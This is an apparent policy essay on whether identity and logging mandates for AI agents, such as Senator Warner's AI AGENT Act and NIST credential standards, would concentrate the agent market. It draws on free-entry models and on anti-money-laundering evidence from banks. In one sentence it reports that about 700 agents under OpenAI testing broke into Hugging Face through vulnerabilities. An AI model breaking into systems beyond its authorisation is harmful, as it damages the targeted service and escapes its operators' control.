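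New York's legislature has passed the Stealth Crawler Prohibition Act, which would require bots that crawl websites to identify themselves and was awaiting the governor's decision in early August 2026. Internet Archive (2026), the non-profit library that preserves copies of web pages, objected that the duty would fall on every operator of automated access, including libraries, researchers and journalists. EFF asked the governor to veto the bill, arguing that it attacks anonymity when the real technical problem is bots that overload servers.

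### Who writes the standard

A similar bill, the Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, reached the US House in late July. The News/Media Alliance, a trade association for more than 2,000 media brands, wrote it, according to AdExchanger's *A New Bill Targets ‘Bad Bots’ That Scrape Websites Without Permission*. The law would benefit the Alliance's own industry, because a publisher that knows whose bot is visiting its site can block the bot or charge its operator. It wouldn't obviously help large agent providers, except that they can pay the charges.

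Technical standards are a less visible way for firms to gain an advantage. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026), economists at the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reviewed the replies to NIST in *Securing AI Agent Systems*. Many firms want agents to carry checkable credentials, and several are promoting their own design as the foundation. GoDaddy, for example, sells domain names and proposes an agent naming service built on them. Whichever design NIST picks, its developer will already have built to it, and every other firm will have to do so. In the free-entry model, this raises the fixed cost F for everyone but the winner.

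On this view, a voluntary standard would not help much. Courts would probably use it to judge whether a firm had been careful, and government buyers and insurers would write it into their requirements. A small provider could legally ignore the standard and still lose most of its large customers.

Wallsten and Oh Lam do not think anyone has captured the process yet. Replies came from model makers, identity vendors, cloud platforms and security firms, and Wallsten and Oh Lam judge that none of these layers is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to decide the outcome. That seems right for identity vendors, who sell incompatible products in a young market, but it is harder to accept for model makers, since Anthropic has 55% of business spending on model APIs, according to Menlo's 2026 figures. They also say ACT was the only respondent to raise competition directly, but Consensys raised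 it in its own letter.

Small developers can also take part in setting standards. *Writing to NIST* (moto-westai, 2026) explains that one small developer wrote even though NIST would be hearing from Cisco, Microsoft, IBM and CrowdStrike, because the large vendors were not describing AI that runs on the customer's own machines. A single letter takes little time, but standards work goes on for years, and a company with a standards department can attend every meeting.

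*Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) adds a reason to doubt that captured standards would improve safety much. In its model, a vendor chooses how open to be to audits and how much to spend on preventing harm, and its customer then decides how closely to monitor it. Buyers require a minimum level of openness. The vendor offers only that minimum, because more openness costs money and makes penalties more likely. Customers who would find it hard to leave gain little from monitoring, so they monitor less, and the vendor then spends less on prevention.

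In their worked example, harm occurs 60% of the time if the vendor does nothing to prevent it. Prevention lowers this to 27% when switching vendors is fairly easy, but only to 37% when it is hard. They chose these numbers for illustration and take switching costs as given. But if a mandate left customers with fewer certified vendors to switch to, then by the same logic, harm would be more likely.

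### Identity that comes with hosting

A cloud company can include an agent's identity in the price of running the agent. Amazon sells a service called AgentCore for running agents. Cloudflare described needing a way to register the public keys of AgentCore's customers at scale, so that sites behind its network could recognise their agents. A start-up that hosts its agent on AgentCore can therefore get a recognised identity with little work, while one that uses its own servers has to handle its keys and get Cloudflare to recognise them.

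This kind of bundling probably helps small agent providers, since the cloud company spreads the fixed cost over all its customers. Concentration would instead appear among hosts and identity issuers. An independent issuer would have to compete with an identity that seems free, and a customer who left the cloud service would presumably have to register again elsewhere.

Balázs Nemethi of Agent Community made a related criticism of Cloudflare in August 2025. He argued that the best experience is inside Cloudflare's own network, because the company checks agents' identities, applies sites' admission policies and supplies the traffic analysis. If the signal that sites trust depends on one company's registry, new and niche agents start at a disadvantage.

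Cloudflare's answer is an open format for registries, which would list the addresses where sites can find agents' keys. Anyone could publish one, so a university could list research bots and a trade body could list its members' shopping agents. This would meet much of the objection if site owners imported such lists. Most owners probably keep the default settings, though, so the power would stay with whoever chooses the defaults.

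### Agents without a provider

Most proposals assume that a company stands between the user and the agent. The *AI AGENT Act*, a June 2026 discussion draft from Senator Warner's office, would require a "custodial user agent provider" to register with a federal commission before its agents could use the interfaces the bill covers. The commission could let providers register by vouching for themselves. It or a recognised certification body would then evaluate each registration within 180 days.

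It is unclear how a mandate would treat someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Either they count as their own provider and have to register, or nobody can register for them and the interfaces stay closed to their agent. A hobbyist could tolerate having to vouch for themselves, but an outside evaluation designed for companies might be too much of a burden, and subscribing to a large provider's agent instead would be easier.

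Some organisations do not have that option. The developers at moto-westai say that military, healthcare and critical infrastructure users cannot send data to cloud-based identity brokers. If a mandate routed every identity check through such a broker, these users would have to do without agents or seek an exemption. Users who rent machines to run their own agents might not avoid the checks either, because *Visibility into AI Agents* suggests that cloud companies could ask large users to prove that their agents carry identifiers.

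Self-hosted agents can still have identities. In China's national identity layer, an agent's owner registers its key without going through a provider. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* lists Goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, as a Cloudflare partner. But Goose comes from the payments company Block, which has engineers to maintain its signatures. Someone running a heavily modified copy might have more trouble getting it recognised.

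### Weak points in the argument

The most serious objection is that compliance may cost little compared with AI itself. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) identifies compute and capital as the most immediate barriers, since only a few companies can afford to train leading models. A $500,000 logging system would be 0.005% of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. For companies that train leading models, the mandate hardly changes F, so the formula predicts almost no effect.

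The objection is weaker for agent providers. They rent models and pay by the token, so the model is a unit cost, and their fixed costs may be little more than a few salaries. For a start-up with other fixed costs of $200,000, a mandate that adds $600,000 quadruples F, as in the worked example. A mandate that adds $20,000 raises F by 10% and has only a slight effect. The case therefore depends on how much compliance would cost an agent provider, and so far the measured effects of comparable rules come mainly from banks.

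The free-entry model also assumes that each firm must build its own system. If providers could rent logging and identity checks for a per-user fee, much of F would become a unit cost, and the market would look more like the last row of the table, which has eight firms instead of four.

Real firms also differ in size. Suppose one provider has 50% of a market, another has 20% and thirty small ones have 1% each, roughly as in the coding market. The HHI is 2,930. Suppose a mandate then drives out half of the small providers. If their customers spread across the remaining firms in proportion to size, the leader's share rises to 59% and the HHI to about 4,035. If those customers all move to other small providers, the HHI rises only to 2,960. The equal-firm model can't distinguish these cases. I would guess that the first is more likely, because customers who left a provider that lacked a certificate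 would probably go to a well-known one.

A provider that has already paid for its logging system has little reason to leave the market, so a mandate would mostly keep start-ups from launching. Some of this effect would be hard to see in any market data.

Finally, the model holds demand fixed. The opposing case starts from the possibility that people would buy more from agents they could trace to someone accountable, which would raise *a* and could let the market support more firms.

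## The case that mandates can open the market

A new firm's agent is hard to trust. If a Google agent orders the wrong shoes, the customer can complain to Google, which has a reputation to protect and can afford to pay compensation. If the agent comes from a start-up founded last month, the customer may not know where to complain. Shops are also wary, because an order from an unfamiliar agent could come from a thief with a stolen card. Customers and shops therefore have good reason to stick with companies they have heard of, which benefit even without credentials. On this view, shared identity helps newcomers most, because it gives everyone who deals with a start-up's agent a legal person to hold responsible.

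Electronic payments offer some support for this. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), which represents US retail banks, argues that consumer protection rules helped digital payments grow. Congress passed the Electronic Fund Transfer Act in 1978, when such payments were new. Under that law, a customer who promptly reports a stolen debit card loses at most $50, whichever bank issued it, so people can open an account at a small bank without first checking how it treats fraud victims. But the CBA's members would gain from similar clarity about agents, and digital payments also grew because they were convenient. To help newcomers in the same way, an identity rule for agents would have to protect their customers as fully as those of established companies.

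People are already buying through AI without such a rule. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* cites a 2025 Morgan Stanley estimate that 23% of Americans had used AI to make purchases over 30 days. Distrust evidently isn't stopping them, though it may be steering them towards well-known assistants.

### Trust in the free-entry model

In the free-entry model, a mandate that raised the fixed cost F from 1 to 4 cut the market from nine firms to four. Suppose the same mandate also makes people willing to pay more, so that a − c, the gap between the most anyone would pay for an agent and the cost of supplying one more, rises from 10 to 20. With b still at 1, the market supports 20/√4 − 1 = 9 firms, the same number as without the mandate, and each sells two units instead of one.

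The number of firms stays the same if a − c grows by the square root of the factor by which F grows. If compliance doubles the fixed cost, a − c has to rise by 41%, and if it adds 10%, a 5% rise is enough. Nobody seems to have measured how much more people would pay for an agent they could trace to someone, but a 41% rise seems a lot to expect from a credential.

That calculation treats all firms as equally trusted, though, and the argument is about newcomers. The model can include a trust gap.

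1. One firm is well known, and for its agent a − c is 10. For an agent from an unknown firm, people would pay 2 less, so a − c is 8.
2. Each firm still expands until its margin equals its own sales (because b = 1). With m newcomers in the market, each newcomer sells (2 × 8 − 10)/(m + 2), which is 6/(m + 2).
3. A newcomer's earnings before fixed costs are the square of its sales. With F = 1, newcomers enter until each sells one unit, which happens when m = 4.

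The known firm then sells three units and the four newcomers sell one each. A mandate might close the trust gap or leave it open, and it might raise the fixed cost by different amounts.

| | Fixed cost | Firms | HHI | Total sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust gap, no mandate | 1 | 5 | 2,653 | 7 |
| Mandate closes the gap cheaply | 1.56 | 7 | 1,429 | 8.75 |
| Mandate closes the gap at high cost | 4 | 4 | 2,500 | 8 |
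| Mandate is costly and the gap remains | 4 | 2 | 5,556 | 6 |

If the mandate closes the gap, even a fourfold rise in the fixed cost leaves the market slightly less concentrated than before, though with one fewer firm. If the gap remains, the market shrinks to the known firm and one rival. The optimistic case therefore depends on the credential creating trust as well as being affordable.

Identity binding alone might close only part of the gap. It gives a user someone to sue, but it doesn't show whether the agent works well or whether its provider could pay damages. It also doesn't require any shop to let the agent in. A bill in the US Senate would require the largest platforms to do so.

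### Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI AGENT Act as S. 5051 on 21 July 2026, three weeks after publishing a discussion draft. In *A Framework for America's AI Future* (2026), his office promises that start-ups "will be able to compete on equal terms with the biggest tech companies". The bill covers agents that consumers authorise to act for them on large online platforms, such as by shopping, booking travel or managing a social media account. The agents' providers would have to register, and the platforms would have to admit the agents. Warner proposed a similar designation scheme for third parties acting on users' behalf in 2019, but Congress never passed it, according to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026).

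The introduced text seems to follow the June draft closely. The U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) has 25 pages, the same as the draft, and cites the same statutes. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the same duties in its analysis of the introduced bill. The introduced text may still contain small edits, so the details below, such as the 180-day limit, come from the draft from Senator Mark Warner's office.

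Providers register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency. Each provider registers once, however many users it has, so registration is a fixed cost. That cost could be very small, because the FTC is allowed, but not required, to let providers self-attest, which means vouching for their own compliance on uniform terms. This might take a start-up a day. The draft has the FTC evaluating providers' registrations, but the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* (2026) from Warner's office describes it as evaluating agents, which could cost more for a provider with several of them.

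The section-by-section summary justifies requiring registration as a way to keep out malicious apps that pose as helpful ones. Its example is "This Is Your Digital Life", the personality quiz that gathered Facebook users' data for the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica.

Under the draft, the FTC may recognise independent certification bodies to speed up vetting. These would publish standards at least as strict as the law and reassess agents periodically. A certified provider would be presumed to comply, and anyone alleging a breach would have to produce evidence to rebut that. The FTC could not recognise a certifier that a single provider or platform owns, controls or supplies with most of its revenue. Five large providers could avoid this rule by each supplying a fifth of a certifier's revenue. The draft also doesn't cap what certifiers charge.

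Under the draft, agents would have to keep real-time records of their actions and make them available to the user on request. This duty is much lighter than the EU's, because the user can have the records deleted and the draft sets no minimum storage period. It would cost a small provider little, since most developers already log what their agents do to debug them. It does less to help strangers trust an agent, because a shop that an agent has cheated gets no right to see the records.

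Agents would also owe their users duties like those of a lawyer or trustee. They could not benefit themselves at the user's expense, and they would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. Users could not waive these duties. Because the duties would apply to every provider, a customer would have less need to study an unknown firm's terms of service, much as the $50 cap makes one bank's debit card about as safe as another's.

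A related rule bars providers from using customers' data for advertising, profiling or sale. Davis Wright Tremaine expects it to push providers towards subscriptions and flat fees, while Warner's office suggests that ads based on context, or even affiliate links, could fund an agent. A large company can give its agent away and cover the cost from other products. Few start-ups can do this, so the rule might favour large providers even though it involves little paperwork.

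### What platforms would have to do

The duty to admit agents would apply to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. They would have to maintain an interface through which a registered agent can do what its user could do, on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. A platform whose own agent competes with outside agents would have to give them functionally equivalent access. Platforms could not legally change the interface to shut agents out.

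Platforms could still protect themselves by limiting how often an agent sends requests and charging for use above the limit, in proportion to the cost and risk of serving it. Warner's office gives the example of an agent that checks a price thousands of times an hour. A small provider with few users would often stay below the limit and pay nothing, so this charge would burden newcomers less than a flat licence fee.

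Suppose a platform turns away a start-up's agent on security grounds. Under the draft it would have to follow a set procedure:

1. The platform must already have filed its privacy and security standards with the FTC, which publishes them.
2. It sends the start-up its reasons and reports the refusal to the FTC, which publishes the report without personal or commercially sensitive details.
3. The start-up gets a period to fix the problem, provisionally 14 days, during which the platform may keep the agent out.
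4. The start-up can appeal to the FTC, which may restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or if the evidence did not support it.

A provider that Cloudflare leaves off its list has no such right. The appeal also costs far less than a lawsuit. But the start-up has to show that the platform was unreasonable, and the draft sets no deadline for the FTC to decide. A firm with six months of cash might run out of money before it wins its appeal.

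### Barriers in the bill

The draft's definition of a provider includes people who operate an agent only for themselves. A hobbyist with an open-weight model would therefore have to register with a federal agency before the agent could use a large shop's interface. A provider's duties of loyalty and of supplying records on request would also apply, even though the hobbyist is both provider and user.

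The draft makes access depend on registering, not on passing the evaluation, which can take 180 days. This suggests that an agent could start work as soon as it is registered. But Warner's office describes certifiers as a way to "accelerate pre-vetting", which implies that vetting comes first. In that case, a start-up that spends $100,000 a month and can't sell anything until the evaluation ends could use up $600,000 if it took the full 180 days, raising a fixed cost of $200,000 to $800,000. An established company would have other revenue in the meantime.

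Platforms could refuse any agent whose provider has not registered. An agent can now sometimes avoid refusal by working through the user's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address such agents and instead creates a separate means of access for registered ones. That access would give platforms a stronger argument for blocking agents that don't use it.

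Nothing in the draft exempts small agent providers. The threshold of 50 million US customers spares small platforms from building interfaces, but it also limits what newcomers gain. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that travel sites block agents especially often, and few of those sites are likely to reach the threshold, so most could keep turning agents away.

Separate interfaces could also be expensive. NIST would have 180 days to identify open protocols for shopping, messaging and other services, but the draft doesn't seem to require platforms to use them. Each platform could set its own security standards. A start-up that wanted to serve customers on ten platforms might have to build ten connections and follow ten sets of rules.

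The maximum fine, at least, would grow with the provider's user base, because the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation. A firm with 200 users would face a far smaller maximum than one with 20 million.

### Whether the duties can work

The fullest published critique is *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026). Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, is sympathetic to the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet verify compliance with the duties it would impose. A useful record would show what an agent did and why, but Goodman argues that the reasons can't currently be explained reliably. When several agents interact, it can be impossible to trace a bad outcome to any one of them.

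This criticism applies more to the duty of loyalty than to the logging duty, because the draft asks only for records of actions. A list of pages visited and payments made could settle many disputes over a purchase, but it would not show whether the agent picked an expensive hotel because the provider earned a commission or because it misread the customer's taste. Goodman also raises this problem, arguing that people's preferences often conflict, that agents have to guess at them, and that an honest wrong guess can look like self-dealing. The ambiguity is a particular problem for newcomers, because an unknown firm is less likely to get the benefit of the doubt and less able to pay lawyers.

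Goodman also worries about political pressure on the registrar. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, so the FTC is now more exposed to politics. An agency that can deregister a provider can remove it from every large platform at once. Large companies also face political pressure, but they have lobbyists, while a start-up may never learn why its registration stalled.

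Rules that force a dominant company to connect outsiders have sometimes opened markets. Goodman cites the Carterfone decision of 1968, in which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, made telephone monopolies let customers attach outside devices to the network. AT&T, the main monopoly, then insisted that such devices connect through protective equipment that it supplied. In the 1970s the FCC replaced this arrangement with a registration scheme that let devices plug straight in if they met published technical limits. Registration helped newcomers because it took control over connections away from AT&T. The AI AGENT Act would do something similar, but unlike a telephone's electrical behaviour, an agent's behaviour can change after testing, whenever its provider updates the model.

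The European record is less encouraging. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to work with outside services, and Goodman notes that it has been hard to enforce against Meta and Apple. Both companies have far more resources than the firms asking for access.

No platform or trade group seems to have published a detailed attack on the AI AGENT Act. The bill doesn't have prominent supporters either. The endorsements that Senator Mark Warner's office released with his AI package praise three other bills and don't mention this one. The bill would probably draw opposition if it advanced. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reports on a broader Senate bill that would stop large platforms from discriminating against outside services. Earlier versions of that bill died amid strong opposition from the technology industry.

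Security is likely to be the platforms' best argument. Davis Wright Tremaine asks how far compulsory access would give attackers more ways into a platform. Warner cited the July attack on Hugging Face when he introduced the bill, but that attack is weak evidence for registration. The roughly 700 agents that carried it out were systems OpenAI was testing. No consumer had authorised them, and they broke in through vulnerabilities instead of asking for access, so registering honest providers would not stop agents like these.

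Finally, the bill does not determine who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The bill doesn't allocate that loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider, though an interagency working group would develop proposals on losses to businesses and the government. This is a serious gap in the trust argument. Customers trusted cards because the law capped their losses, and a registry without a rule on losses would only help them identify whom to complain to.

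### Free, automatic certificates

If the trouble with mandates is the fixed cost, someone could try to remove it. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer that opened to the public in December 2015, did this for the certificates that let websites encrypt their traffic. Before then, site owners usually paid for certificates and installed them by hand. With Let's Encrypt, a program on the owner's server requests a certificate. The issuer sends a random code to place on the site or in its domain records, checks that the code is there, and then sends the certificate. The program also renews it automatically. Because the process is automated, issuing one more certificate costs almost nothing.

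The share of web pages that Firefox users loaded over encrypted connections rose from about 40% when Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to about 80% in 2020. Browsers contributed to the rise by starting to label unencrypted sites "not secure", which worked much like a mandate. The warning would have hurt small sites most if certificates had cost money, but free certificates let a hobbyist comply as easily as a bank.

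*Visibility into AI Agents* suggests copying Let's Encrypt for agents. The difficulty is that Let's Encrypt checks only that whoever requests a certificate controls the domain. It doesn't try to find out who they are, so fraudsters get certificates too. Identity binding requires checking a passport or a company register, which costs money each time unless the state has already done the work, as in Estonia. A free issuer could therefore certify that an agent belongs to a certain domain, and a shop could check how long the domain had existed and whether anyone had complained about it. That would help a small firm with a two-year record more than a new one.

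Issuing credentials for free also tends to concentrate the market for issuers, because commercial rivals can hardly undercut a price of zero. Let's Encrypt, which gives its certificates away, became the largest certificate issuer on the web. Free credentials may therefore be the cheapest option for agent providers but lead to the most concentrated market for identity.

### Exempting small or low-risk agents

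Legislators often exempt firms below a certain size from a duty, and the threshold they choose can strongly affect whether firms grow. If a logging system costs $500,000 to build and the duty starts at 10,000 users, a provider that reaches the threshold faces a cost of $50 per user and might stop growing or split in two. If the duty starts at a million users, the cost is 50 cents per user and hardly affects the decision to grow.

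Size is a poor guide to danger, however. One person with a self-hosted agent can attack a company or run thousands of scams, and a rule that starts at a million users would not cover them. A risk-based threshold avoids this problem because it depends on what the agent does, such as moving money or ordering dangerous materials. China's Opinions and the EU's AI Act both work roughly this way. But a general-purpose agent may both read email and transfer money, so its provider would have to meet the strictest rules or disable the risky functions. Small providers would probably disable them, leaving the more valuable uses to large ones.

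Exemptions are also in tension with the trust argument. If credentials help newcomers win customers, an exempt newcomer without one saves the cost but loses the benefit, and shops may turn its agent away. Letting exempt firms register voluntarily would solve most of this problem if registering is cheap.

### Sharing identity checks

A shared utility checks a customer once and lets many firms use the result, so each firm pays a fee in place of much of the fixed cost of identity binding. Banks have tried this for their KYC duties, with mixed results.

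SWIFT, the cooperative that carries payment messages between banks, has run the KYC Registry since 2014. Banks that hold accounts for one another must check each other, and before the registry each bank sent similar documents to every partner. Now a bank uploads one standard set, SWIFT checks that the set is complete, and the bank chooses who can see it. Several thousand banks use the registry. It had unusual advantages, since its users were already SWIFT members and each bank both checked others and was checked by them.

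Six large Nordic banks founded Invidem in 2019 to collect and check information about their corporate customers, and wound it up within a few years. Singapore's central bank and a group of banks abandoned a similar project in 2018, before it opened, because it would have cost too much.

Such utilities often have a problem with legal responsibility. Under international anti-money-laundering standards, a bank that relies on someone else's check remains responsible if the check was wrong. A cautious bank therefore repeats much of the work and pays for it twice. A utility for agent providers would have the same problem unless the law let providers rely on its answers. Unlike the Nordic banks, though, providers have few old systems to replace and no long-established ways of checking customers to reconcile.

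### Liability relief instead of a ban

Governments could also leave unidentified agents legal and reward identification in court. A provider that bound its agents to identities and kept logs could get a cap on damages or a presumption that it had taken care. Companies already have reason to want this protection. Zweifel-Keegan argues in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that a company's liability under consumer protection law extends to what its autonomous agents do. Ohio has offered a version of this protection for data breaches since 2018. A company whose security programme followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against certain lawsuits, and the standard for the programme depends partly on the company's size.

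Card networks have relied on liability instead of a ban on a much larger scale. In October 2015 they made the shop's side, rather than the card's issuer, pay for counterfeit-card fraud in US shops when the customer's card had a chip and the shop couldn't read chips. No shop had to buy a new terminal, and a café that rarely saw fraud could reasonably keep the old one for years. A legal duty to upgrade would have imposed the same cost on the café as on an electronics store.

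Liability relief is worth less to a start-up than to a large company, which has more money to lose in a lawsuit. A cap on damages also leaves victims with part of the loss. And the threat of full liability is weakest against operators who hide, because a court can't collect from someone it can't identify. The loss would then fall on the shop that accepted the order. Shops would respond by refusing unidentified agents, the outcome that liability relief was supposed to avoid.

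## What anti-money-laundering and identity checks did to banks

Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules are the closest analogue to identity and logging mandates for AI agents among rules whose effect on market structure has been measured. US banks have had to keep transaction records since the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, and the Patriot Act of 2001 added customer identity checks and wider duties to report suspicious activity. An equivalent mandate for AI agents would require agent providers to bind each agent to an identity and log its activity.

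The best evidence comes from 2012, when the US tightened anti-money-laundering enforcement. *The Weight of Compliance* (Ağca, Slutzky and Zeume, 2026) compared counties that the government had designated as drug-trafficking areas with other counties, before and after the change. Small banks shrank and large banks grew in the designated counties, while the total number of branches changed about as much as elsewhere. The shift is smaller than some of the published coefficients suggest, and weakest when the compared counties are most alike.

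### The 2012 crackdown

Congress passed no major AML law in 2012, but enforcement became much harsher. In November regulators stripped First Bank of Delaware of its charter over AML failures, and in December HSBC agreed to pay $1.9 billion. About half of AML enforcement actions from 2002 to 2011 included a fine, compared with about 90% from 2012 to 2015. Banks responded by hiring more compliance staff, including 4,000 at JPMorgan and 3,000 at HSBC.

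Every US bank faced the same regulators, so the researchers needed places where the crackdown affected banks more. They used High Intensity Drug Trafficking Areas, a federal designation that covered about 17% of counties in 2012. Drug trafficking creates money to launder, and these counties produced 74% of suspicious activity reports that year with only 53% of bank branches. In a 2015 survey of about 500 community banks (small, mostly local lenders), a bank with all its deposits in designated counties also spent more on compliance staff than a similar-sized bank with none. Relative to assets, the difference was about a fifth of the average bank's spending, and it was smaller for larger banks.

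Ağca and colleagues then used federal data on every physical branch from 2010 to 2016, covering about 85,800 branches a year. They measured how each bank's presence in designated counties changed after 2012, subtracted the change in other counties, and compared the results for large and small banks. They counted a bank as large if it was in the top 1% by deposits and had at least 100 branches.

| Change in designated counties after 2012, relative to other counties | Branches | Deposits |
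|---|---|---|
| All banks in the county | 0.003 (not significant) | 0.020 (weakly significant) |
| Small banks | −0.026 | −0.323 |
| Large banks compared with small ones | 0.058 | 0.669 |
| The same gap, with the strictest controls | 0.033 | 0.331 |

The strictest controls remove anything that happened to one bank everywhere in a given year, or to every bank in one county. They leave only the gap between large and small banks, so the row with these controls can't show whether small banks shrank or large banks grew. The row above can show this, and adding −0.026 and 0.058 gives large banks a gain of 0.032. But with looser controls the gain is only 0.007, so the evidence that small banks shrank is firmer than the evidence that large banks grew.

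### How big the shift was

The outcomes are measured on an inverse hyperbolic sine scale, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but also works at zero, when a bank has left the county. For a whole county, a coefficient of 0.020 means about 2%. Coefficients for a single bank in a single county can't be read as percentages in the same way, because the typical bank there has only one branch.

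Closing that branch lowers the transformed branch count by 0.88, so a coefficient of −0.026 is what you would see if about three in every hundred such banks left a designated county because of the crackdown. The deposit coefficient of −0.323 is much larger but consistent with the same exit rate, because losing all of a typical bank's deposits in a county lowers the transformed figure by about 11.3, and 3% of that is 0.34. With a measure of change designed to handle banks entering and leaving, the deposit coefficient for small banks was −0.042, a fall of roughly 4%.

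The effect appeared at once and reached full size after two years. The gap between large and small banks also survived most of the checks:

| Test | Gap in branches | Gap in deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, strictest controls | 0.033 | 0.331 |
| Large bank defined as assets above $1 billion | 0.094 | 0.936 |
| Compared only with neighbouring counties | 0.038 | 0.278 |
| Without counties in a housing boom | 0.030 | 0.276 |
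| Within 50 miles of a Drug Enforcement Administration office | 0.044 | 0.448 |
| Within 50 miles of a Justice Department office | 0.016 (not significant) | 0.284 |
| Matched with similar counties | 0.023 (not significant) | 0.211 |
| Counties picked at random | 0.000 (not significant) | −0.039 (not significant) |

Designated counties are typically about six times as populous as the others, and richer. If large banks came to prefer cities after 2012 for reasons unrelated to money laundering, the main result would look much the same, because its controls can't remove a change that affects large banks in one type of county. The best test of this matches each designated county with up to three similar counties in the same state. It keeps only 264 designated counties, and the gap in branches and the shrinkage of small banks are no longer statistically significant, though the gap in deposits still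 is. So AML enforcement probably did move business towards large banks, but perhaps by only two-thirds as much as the main estimates imply.

Mergers and bank failures followed similar trends in both types of county, so they don't explain the difference. Small banks' earlier profitability, capital and funding did little to predict which of them would leave. This suggests that the crackdown did not simply clear out banks that were already failing, though the data did not cover the quality of management or compliance.

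### Lending and the local economy

Large banks filled the lending gap when small banks left, even though a local lender may know a shopkeeper whom a national bank's scoring system would reject. Relative to small banks, large banks made about 14% more small-business loans under the Community Reinvestment Act, a law that encourages banks to lend in poorer areas, and 14% to 20% more mortgages, depending on the purpose. Nearly all the extra business loans were under $100,000.

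Total lending in the designated counties did not fall relative to other counties, and home improvement lending rose by about 9%. The estimate for home purchase loans is close to zero and precise. The estimate for the value of loans backed by the Small Business Administration is also close to zero, but so imprecise that a fall of a third would have been hard to detect.

The local economy seems to have done slightly better. The number of business establishments rose by 1% relative to other counties, and the number with fewer than 100 workers rose by 1.4% to 2.2%. Employment in shops, hotels and restaurants rose by about 4%. House listing prices rose by 5%, although an index that covers all homes rose by less than 2%. Prices rose somewhat more in poorer neighbourhoods. Loan defaults and most types of crime did not change.

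Ağca and colleagues suggest that the remaining banks were better at lending, or at least at the standardised, secured lending that large banks do. That is plausible, but total employment didn't rise, and it fell among small establishments, by as much as 0.138 on the transformed scale for those with 20 to 99 workers. Ağca and colleagues attribute this to new firms starting small, which doesn't obviously explain a fall in total jobs. It's safer to conclude that borrowers weren't visibly harmed than that concentration made these counties richer.

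### What the checks cost banks of different sizes

The most quoted figures come from a 2018 survey by LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which put the cost of AML compliance at 0.83% of assets for small banks and 0.08% for large ones. LexisNexis sells identity checks and compliance software, so it gains when banks worry about these costs. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis report from the same year, based on a survey of community banks, found relative costs eight times as high for small banks as for large ones. That gap is striking because even the "large" banks in a survey of community banks are fairly small.

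The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated compliance costs task by task at 11 banks and credit unions for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). Anti-money-laundering compliance took about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest, roughly three times the share at the three largest (about 0.6%). GAO says these 11 institutions can't represent the whole industry.

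Bank size did not fully explain the differences in compliance costs in GAO's sample. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO Estimates Bank Costs for AML/BSA Compliance* (2020) reports that community banks spent between 0.4% and 2.4% of operating expenses on compliance, so at least one spent a smaller share than either of the two very large banks (0.5% and 0.7%). A large credit union spent the highest share, 4.9%, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*. GAO attributes such differences to the banks' customers and to how the banks organise compliance work.

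GAO's figures also show that much of the cost is not fixed. Checking customers made up 29% of the total on average and filing reports 28%, and both grow with the number of customers and transactions. Software and outside vendors accounted for only 17%. Checking a new customer cost $15 on average, ranging from $5 to $44, and took over an hour of staff time for a business account and half an hour for a personal one. The smallest institution spent about $14,000 on AML in the year, and the highest total at any institution was about $21 million.

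A compliance bill of $14,000 would not keep many firms out of a market. The bill can be that low because US law requires a compliance programme that matches the bank's risks, so a credit union that opens fewer than 200 accounts a year doesn't need JPMorgan's systems. A logging rule that required every firm to use the same software would be much harder on small firms than AML rules are.

The longest data series comes from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, whose members regulate mostly small banks. *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025) uses its annual surveys from 2015 to 2024 to compare the smallest quarter of respondents with the largest. Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year.

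| Share of each expense that banks attribute to compliance | Smallest quarter | Largest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |
| Accounting and audit | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Consulting | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |

The ranges cover the ten years. Smaller banks reported a higher share in every category every year, though the legal gap was statistically significant only in 2017. The consulting gap is the widest, probably because a bank without in-house experts has to hire outside ones. A small agent provider would be in the same position.

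These figures cover all banking regulation, so they are weak evidence about anti-money-laundering rules in particular. They are also bankers' own estimates, and bankers who dislike a rule may overstate its cost. The survey leaves out large banks, since its largest quarter started at only $441 million in assets in 2015 and $922 million in 2024. The staffing gap narrowed from 6.8 percentage points in 2015 to 4.3 in 2024.

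### California after the Patriot Act

Dolar and Shughart (2012), in *The USA Patriot Act's differential impact on large and small banks*, studied banks from 1996 to 2007 in California counties that the government had labelled high-risk for money laundering. The average bank in the sample held 92% of its deposits in such counties. Dolar and Shughart compared running costs across five size classes before and after the Act and concluded that compliance burdened the smaller banks disproportionately.

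After the Act, running costs relative to earning assets were about 35% lower at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets than at banks with under $250 million. Around 22 points of that gap seem to predate the law, leaving about 12 that appeared afterwards. The gap did not clearly widen for the very largest banks.

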